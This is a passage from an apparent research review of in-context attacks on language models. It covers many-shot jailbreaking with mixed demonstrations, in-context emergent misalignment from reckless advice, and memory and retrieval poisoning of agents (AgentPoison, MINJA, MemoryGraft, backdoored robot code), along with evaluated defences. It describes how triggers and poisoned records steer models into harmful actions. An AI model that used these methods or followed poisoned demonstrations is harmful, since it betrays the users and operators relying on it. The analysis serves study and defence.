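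The researchers' regression also suggests that harmless demonstrations would be a weak defence. Cutting Gemma's odds of compliance tenfold would require more than 90,000 of them, if the trend held that far. In the many-shot tests, one refusal at the end of the prompt had a much larger effect on Llama.

### The resistance of GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low with every mixture. The slight amplification would raise a compliance rate of 10% to about 11%, and the regression used some 42,000 replies, enough to detect very small effects. Dai and Patel guess that the amplification occurred because the model's safety training covered many-shot attacks but not mixed demonstrations, though an effect this small hardly needs an explanation.

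The resistance is impressive, but the tests stopped at 128 demonstrations, half the number at which the attack worked consistently on Claude 2.0. This resistance also doesn't protect against someone who can change the model itself. For example, the researchers generated the answers in their demonstrations, including the harmful ones, with an "abliterated" copy of GPT-OSS-20B, whose refusals had been removed.

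### When harmless demonstrations stopped mattering

OLMo's developers released versions of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could repeat the test on each. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example replies. The second was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The last was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

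After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of the model complying with a harmful request by 1.38. After DPO, $\beta_2$ was −0.011. Reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left $\beta_2$ nearly unchanged at −0.012. Neither value differed significantly from zero.

The paper calls preference optimisation (DPO) the critical stage in its abstract, but in its results section it says only that the change coincides with that stage. The more cautious wording is sensible because the result comes from a single model, and DPO introduced new training data as well as a new method. The benefit was also limited to harmless demonstrations, since harmful ones still raised compliance in the finished model.

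### Order and format

The main tests always put the harmful demonstrations last, which was the most effective position overall. With 32 of each kind, moving the harmful ones from the end to the start lowered compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, the order changed compliance by at most two points.

Harmful demonstrations in the middle, with harmless ones on both sides, had about as little effect as those at the start. Alternating or shuffling the two kinds gave results in between. The effect therefore depended on whether any harmful demonstrations were close to the query. With only 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, Gemma complied with 51.1% of queries when those 16 came last and 22–32% in the other arrangements, compared with 22.4% without demonstrations.

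Models can also copy the format of the demonstrations without complying. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help, and used 32 demonstrations of each kind. Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with "Answer:". Gemma copied the offer to help in 52.1% of the replies in which it complied, but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

The researchers infer that refusal in Gemma overrides whatever the demonstrations show, while Llama handles format and compliance separately. Gemma's refusals might instead have a fixed wording from training, which would produce the same numbers. The evidence for Llama is stronger, because when three quarters of the demonstrations were harmless, it still copied "Answer:" at a high rate even though it complied less often than it did without demonstrations. Similarly, CoT demonstrations can teach a model how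 to lay out an answer without improving its reasoning.

The cheerful opening raised the compliance rate by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, perhaps because a reply that starts by offering help is more likely to provide it. In Gemma, it lowered the rate by 19 to 23 points. The researchers suggest that the phrase makes Gemma more cautious or disrupts its usual way of complying, but they tested neither idea.

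### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In all these tests, the query was itself a harmful request. *Emergent misalignment* is a broader effect, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

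Later in 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that demonstrations could have the same effect without any change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompts in the earlier work as repeated blocks of a question and a bad answer, followed by an empty space for the model's own answer. Afonin and colleagues explained the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. But a model can follow a context either by consulting the text as information or by continuing the behaviour it shows.

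To separate these, Liu, Wang and colleagues used eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. One prompt presented the advice as demonstrations, each with a user's question and the assistant's answer. The other presented the same answers as document excerpts. The researchers then asked 64 other questions and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

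With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ten separate sets of advice, demonstrations about finance made 30.6% of replies misaligned, compared with 0.6% for documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. In one later test, a reply to a question about loneliness after moving abroad advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each reply found a similar gap.

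### What makes the model continue

The two versions differ in several ways, so the researchers also presented one set of financial advice in other forms:

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
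| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when the labels presented the advice as bad examples or case reports. With an instruction to imitate, careful advice of matching length produced no misaligned replies, while reckless advice produced 54.3% in both subjects. The effect therefore needed both bad content and a cue to continue it.

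Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern. A model that gives reckless answers when told to imitate them is doing as the user asked. The plain demonstrations are more worrying, because they had a large effect without that instruction.

Some models' replies depended on the source of the advice. In real multi-turn conversations with an instruction to continue the pattern, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports when the bad answers came from its own earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time when they came from a software tool. Gemini followed bad answers about equally often from either source.

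Many models didn't show the effect. With plain demonstrations, Grok 4.1's rate of misaligned replies reached 10.9% for finance, and Kimi K2.5's only 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies, though the researchers collected only 32 replies per condition. A model that gives misaligned replies 5% of the time would give none in 32 about one time in five. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with up to 128 demonstrations.

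More demonstrations did not strengthen the effect in Gemini. With financial advice, the rate fell from around 40% for two to eight demonstrations to 7.8% for 64, as refusals became more common. Many-shot jailbreaking shows the opposite trend. The researchers used only one set of advice for this test, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt may explain the decline.

Against two fixed attacks on Gemini, a system message describing the advice as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned replies from 40–56% to none out of 105 in each of four tests. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the message.

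### A character or a pattern

One explanation for the spread to other subjects is that the model adopts a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes this part of a general account of AI assistants, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A bad answer is then evidence about what kind of character is speaking. Someone who gives reckless financial advice is more likely to be reckless about other things, so the model's answers on other subjects change too.

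Most of the evidence for this account comes from fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues point out that training on insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. This fits the account because writing such code on request is poor evidence of bad character. OpenAI reports that a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o's internal activity mediates emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which demonstrations of a trait in a prompt shifted the same internal directions as training did. They are unsure how complete their account is.

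Other results make the fine-tuning evidence less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and attributed an apparently quick recovery to differences in response length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Liu, Wang and colleagues reduced some of these problems by matching response lengths, using new questions and having human raters check replies.

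The model may infer what kind of character is speaking, or it may just continue a pattern in the prompt, such as a reckless tone. A gradual build-up of evidence is consistent with both explanations. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B demonstrations of traits such as psychopathy. Its answers changed slowly at first, then suddenly, then levelled off. A Bayesian model of a choice between two characters predicted the probabilities closely (r = 0.98 on held-out data). But the same equation can describe a choice between any two rules, and the researchers also applied it to flipped sentiment labels, which involve no character.

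The framing experiments also give each account some support. The character account correctly predicts that advice in a document will have little effect, because the advice describes somebody else. But it also implies that an assistant's own earlier answers should be strong evidence about its character. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' multi-turn tests, those answers made at most 4.8% of replies misaligned without an instruction to continue, which favours the pattern account. A defender of the character account could reply that safety training makes the Assistant hard to change in a normal chat, while a page of demonstrations with a blank at the end looks like a different kind of text, with a different speaker.

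A model's resistance to one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to Dai and Patel's demonstrations, but 20.3% of its replies were misaligned when Liu, Wang and colleagues gave it reckless financial advice with an instruction to continue it. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that marked this condition. However, changing the activity along that direction affected behaviour no more clearly than changing it along random directions, so the direction doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

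Dai and Patel's results rule out the crudest pattern, "the assistant always complies", for three of their four models. Dilution in Llama and Gemma fits the character account well, but the finished OLMo model's behavior fits a narrower pattern of complying with harmful requests. Character alone can't easily explain Llama's refusals that begin with "Answer:", so a model may copy the format of the demonstrations while inferring something broader from their content.

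A pattern like "recommend the extreme option", which is broad enough to cover both financial advice and loneliness abroad, is hard to distinguish from a character trait. To help separate the two, a researcher could mix demonstrations of reckless answers about finance with careful answers about medicine, then ask about finance and other subjects. If the model infers a character, the careful answers should make it less reckless on every subject, including finance. If it has learned a separate pattern for each subject, it should remain just as reckless about finance.

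## Demonstrations retrieved from databases and agent memory

In many deployed systems, software picks the demonstrations for each query from a store of earlier examples. Anyone who can get text into that store may be able to write a demonstration that appears in someone else's prompt. That could be another user, someone who edits a public web page, or the author of a file the system reads while working.

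### How stored examples reach the prompt

One route is a search for examples that resemble the query, which can raise accuracy, as it did for GPT-3. Each record in the store is a pair $(k_i, v_i)$, an earlier query and its solution. When a new query $q$ arrives, the software compares its vector from the encoder $E$ with that of every stored query:

$$\text{sim}(q, k_i) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(k_i)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(k_i) \rVert}$$

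It then copies the $K$ highest-scoring records into the prompt as demonstrations. The score measures only how similar the two queries are, so a record with a wrong solution, or one written by a stranger, can rank as high as any other.

Agents, which act through software tools, open a second route because they create records themselves. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe the cycle:

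1. The agent receives a task $q$ and retrieves similar past tasks, along with the steps it took to do them.
2. With those records as demonstrations, it writes and carries out new steps $R_q$.
3. If the task counts as a success, the software adds the pair to the memory, $M \leftarrow M \cup \{(q, R_q)\}$.
4. The next similar task retrieves the new record.

A bad record can therefore lead to more bad records. Some systems also condense their records into general procedures. For example, *SkillPoison* (2026) describes how Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable workflows from past tasks. *SkillJack* (2026) points out that a poisoned record can become a separately stored skill this way, so deleting the record may not be enough.

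Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), 16.3% of a model's outputs matched a stored attempt by chance when the prompt contained only the task, and 34.3% matched when the prompt also included the stored attempts. The model's rate of repeating the worst attempt rose more (from 0.7% to 3.1%) than its rate of repeating the best (from 1.1% to 1.8%), though the prompt didn't show which was which.

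### A trigger that controls retrieval

In the ICLAttack and BadChain experiments, the poisoned demonstrations were already in the prompt. With retrieval, they reach the prompt only if they rank above the ordinary records. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add a few records to the store, knows the encoder, and can put a trigger into the query. The method searches for a trigger that moves the embedding of any query containing it close to the poisoned records and away from the ordinary ones. Queries without the trigger still retrieve ordinary records, so the agent handles them normally.

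They tested three agents. These are the results with GPT-3.5 and one of two types of encoder, in percent except for the record counts:

| Agent | Poisoned records | Records in the store | Retrieved only poisoned records | Then took the target action | Harmful end result | Clean accuracy, before and during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 23,000 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 91.6, 91.1 |
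| Question answering | 4 | 10,000 | 65.5 | 73.6 | 58.6 | 66.7, 65.7 |
| Health records | 2 | 700 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 58.3 | 73.0, 72.9 |

Averaged over all the tests, which included Llama 3 models, retrieval succeeded 81.2% of the time and the harmful end result, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of cases. The abstract gives an average attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure. It also says that less than 0.1% of the records were poisoned, which is true for the first two agents but not for the one with two poisoned records in 700, or about 0.3%.

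Even 62.6% may be too high, because the measure seems to include some ordinary mistakes. In one question-answering test with Llama 3, using a trigger chosen by BadChain's method, all the records the agent retrieved were poisoned 1.2% of the time. The agent never took the target action in those cases, yet the end result counted as harmful 45.1% of the time. That agent got about half its questions wrong without any attack.

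Triggers made for one encoder often worked on others, so the attacker does not have to know the encoder. But the attacker still has to get the trigger into someone else's query.

### An attacker who can only ask questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that needs neither kind of access. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker picks a subject, such as a particular patient, and tries to make the agent use another patient's data whenever someone asks about the first. The attacker's queries lead the agent to write this false substitution into its own reasoning, and the agent stores the result. When a victim later asks an ordinary question about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records because they are similar to the question, so the victim's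 query needs no added trigger.

Dong and colleagues tested a health-records agent on two hospital databases, a web-shopping agent, and a question-answering agent they built, using GPT-4 and in some cases GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a poisoned record, and the agent followed the false reasoning on 76.8% of the victims' queries. This second rate ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for swapping products with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated queries fell by less than two percentage points, except in question answering, where it fell by ten. They suspect that poisoned records had displaced useful ones there.

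MINJA needs less access than AgentPoison but used a much larger share of the traffic. The attacker sent 15 different queries for every 50 from other users (10 for every 30 in question answering), or about a quarter of the total. More ordinary traffic sometimes weakened the attack. When the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate for swapping products fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. The results therefore don't show how well the attack would work on a busy service with many thousands of records.

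### Demonstrations that lead to defective code

Demonstrations can also affect physical machines. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, studied robots whose control programs come from a language model. The model sees demonstrations that pair an instruction with a program, then writes a program for a new instruction. The attack has three parts:

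1. Half of the demonstrations contain a trigger word in the instruction and a call to a particular function in the program.
2. When a user's instruction contains such a word, the model includes the same call in its new program.
3. The function, which the attacker also supplied, works normally until the robot's camera detects a certain object, then does something harmful.

With GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on simulated household tasks and 83.3% on simulated object handling. On the handling tasks, clean accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In a closed-road test with the trigger object present, a full-size self-driving vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs. The camera failed to recognise the object in the other two. The vehicle hit no boxes in runs without the object.

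The defect was hard to find. Five programmers checked 20 of the generated programs and noticed nothing wrong, because the calls looked normal and the function's code was hidden. When they could see that code, they identified 65% of the programs as defective, taking about 15 minutes each. A backdoor scanner found 5%. Adding up to eight clean demonstrations lowered the ASR from 95.2% to 80.6% on one image-reasoning task.

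The collision rate overstates the role of the poisoned demonstrations. They made the model call a function, but a defect in that function caused the harm. An attacker who can install functions on a robot could put the same defect in one that every program uses, without changing the demonstrations. Poisoning the demonstrations makes the attack selective, since most programs never call the defective function and so seem safe.

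### Showing the model instead of telling it

An attacker who wants an agent to skip a safety check can inject an instruction to skip it, or a demonstration in which the agent skipped the check on an earlier task and succeeded. MemoryGraft injects demonstrations through a document that leads a data-analysis agent to fill its memory with records of successes that never happened. Srivastava and He found that a small number of these records could make up a large share of what the agent later retrieved for ordinary tasks. However, the attack assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documents, and an attacker who can exploit that may not need to tamper with its memory.

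Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested both kinds on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, each running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often the agent saved the planted text and how often saved text affected a later session. The overall rate in the last column is the product of the two.

| Agent | Planted text | Saved | Affected a later session, if saved | Overall |
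|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw | False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| HERMES | Explicit command | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| HERMES | False record of a past success | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |

Both agents saved false records more readily than commands but were less likely to act on the records. Commands therefore worked better overall, although the two sets of tests may have differed in other ways. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents partly to how they use memory. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model searches for it.

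### Ranking instructions by source

The main training method against injected instructions teaches the model whose instructions take priority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), the model learns to defer to the more privileged source when two instructions conflict, so text in a web page can't override the developer's instructions. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first such training used three levels of priority, and no published method had gone beyond three or four.

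This training probably doesn't cover demonstrations. A false record of a past success contains no instruction, so there may be no conflict for the model to resolve. The developer also put the retrieved records in the prompt so that the model would imitate them. The training data can omit such records too. For example, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds its examples by planting malicious instructions in tool outputs, which trains the model to ignore commands but not suspicious records of past actions.

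Ranking could even make some attacks stronger. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to give more influence to text with a privileged label. If HERMES copies a poisoned record into the system prompt, that record gets the most trusted label.

A model may be able to learn to weigh examples by source. Grok 4.1 continued a pattern of reckless advice much more often when the earlier answers were its own than when they came from a tool. This is difficult with agent memory because a poisoned record usually looks like the agent's own work, and in MINJA the agent writes the record itself.

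### Newer agents and reported incidents

Recent tests on current models mostly plant instructions or false facts. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, at least to memories meant to change how it used tools, saving 15 of 200.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in a tool's output and measured how often it affected GPT-5.6 Luna's later tasks with each of five memory systems. The rate was 8–21%, depending on the memory system, and 9–46% after the researchers optimised the instruction's wording. It was at most 5.3% when the tasks came from several areas and the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

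An injected instruction may become a demonstration in these systems, because if the agent obeys it, the record of that task can also enter the memory. In one system, A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained the optimised instruction included copies that the agent had saved in later sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records could make the instruction look like established practice, but they don't distinguish repeated copies of the command from records of the agent obeying it.

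Dash and colleagues cite real-world incidents of memory poisoning involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions incidents of people manipulating Meta's customer-support agents with false information. Neither paper identifies these as attacks with poisoned demonstrations. AgentPoison, MINJA, MemoryGraft and the attack on embodied agents were all experiments, so they show that such attacks are possible but not that anyone has used one against a deployed system.

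### Filtering stored examples

Filters that look for malicious commands often miss false records. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors, then retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory attacks. The "no obvious sign" column covers false records of success, false facts and poisoned skills.

| Detector | Caught, attacks with explicit signs | Caught, attacks with no obvious sign | Harmless inputs flagged |
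|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, adapted | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, adapted | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any query that might be risky. It caught 123 of 135 MINJA queries about swapping patients, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. In web shopping it flagged no harmless queries but caught only 53 of 135 attacks. A prompt written specifically for the health-records agent caught 131 of 135 attacks on that agent and none in web shopping. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for filters that give each record a trust score, where a badly chosen threshold either blocks every record or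 lets subtle attacks through.

### Checking where a record came from

Dash and colleagues recommend *provenance tracking*, which means storing the origin of each record so that the software can give less weight to untrusted ones. They didn't measure how well it works. It would be a suitable defense against MemoryGraft, whose records come from an outside document. Against MINJA, the software would also have to store which user's query led to each record, because the agent writes the records itself and a label saying so wouldn't show which ones to distrust.

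Genuine records can also mislead. *MemForm* (2026) includes tests in which every record in the memory is authentic, so checking each record's origin would reveal no problem, but the selection favours an action that worked in other circumstances and may be wrong for the next task.

Giving each user a separate memory would block the basic form of MINJA, but each user's agent would have fewer examples to learn from. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still take over the victim's account, though that is far harder than asking a few questions as an ordinary user.

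### Voting over separate groups

Another defence limits the influence of retrieved records that may be bad. The software splits the records into $g$ groups, runs the model once on each group, and takes the most common answer. If the clean groups all give the right answer, the vote is safe as long as fewer than half of the groups contain a poisoned record. With nine records in three groups, one poisoned record can spoil only one answer, and the other two outvote it. When Jiao and colleagues gave models all the demonstrations together, the models sometimes followed a single wrong one even when there were seven correct ones.

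Chen and colleagues argue that voting would hardly help against AgentPoison because all the retrieved records can be poisoned, but they didn't test this. The argument only works if the attacker plants enough records to fill most of the groups. They also report that a single poisoned record achieved 62.0% retrieval success on average. If the agent retrieves several records, one poisoned record can't fill all the places, so voting might well stop that version of the attack.

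The defence runs the model $g$ times for each query, each time with only a fraction of the demonstrations. Nine groups of one demonstration each would tolerate four poisoned records, but GPT-3 sometimes performed worse with one demonstration than with none. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Labels and numbers are easy to compare, but two correct plans for a robot may have almost no lines of code in common.
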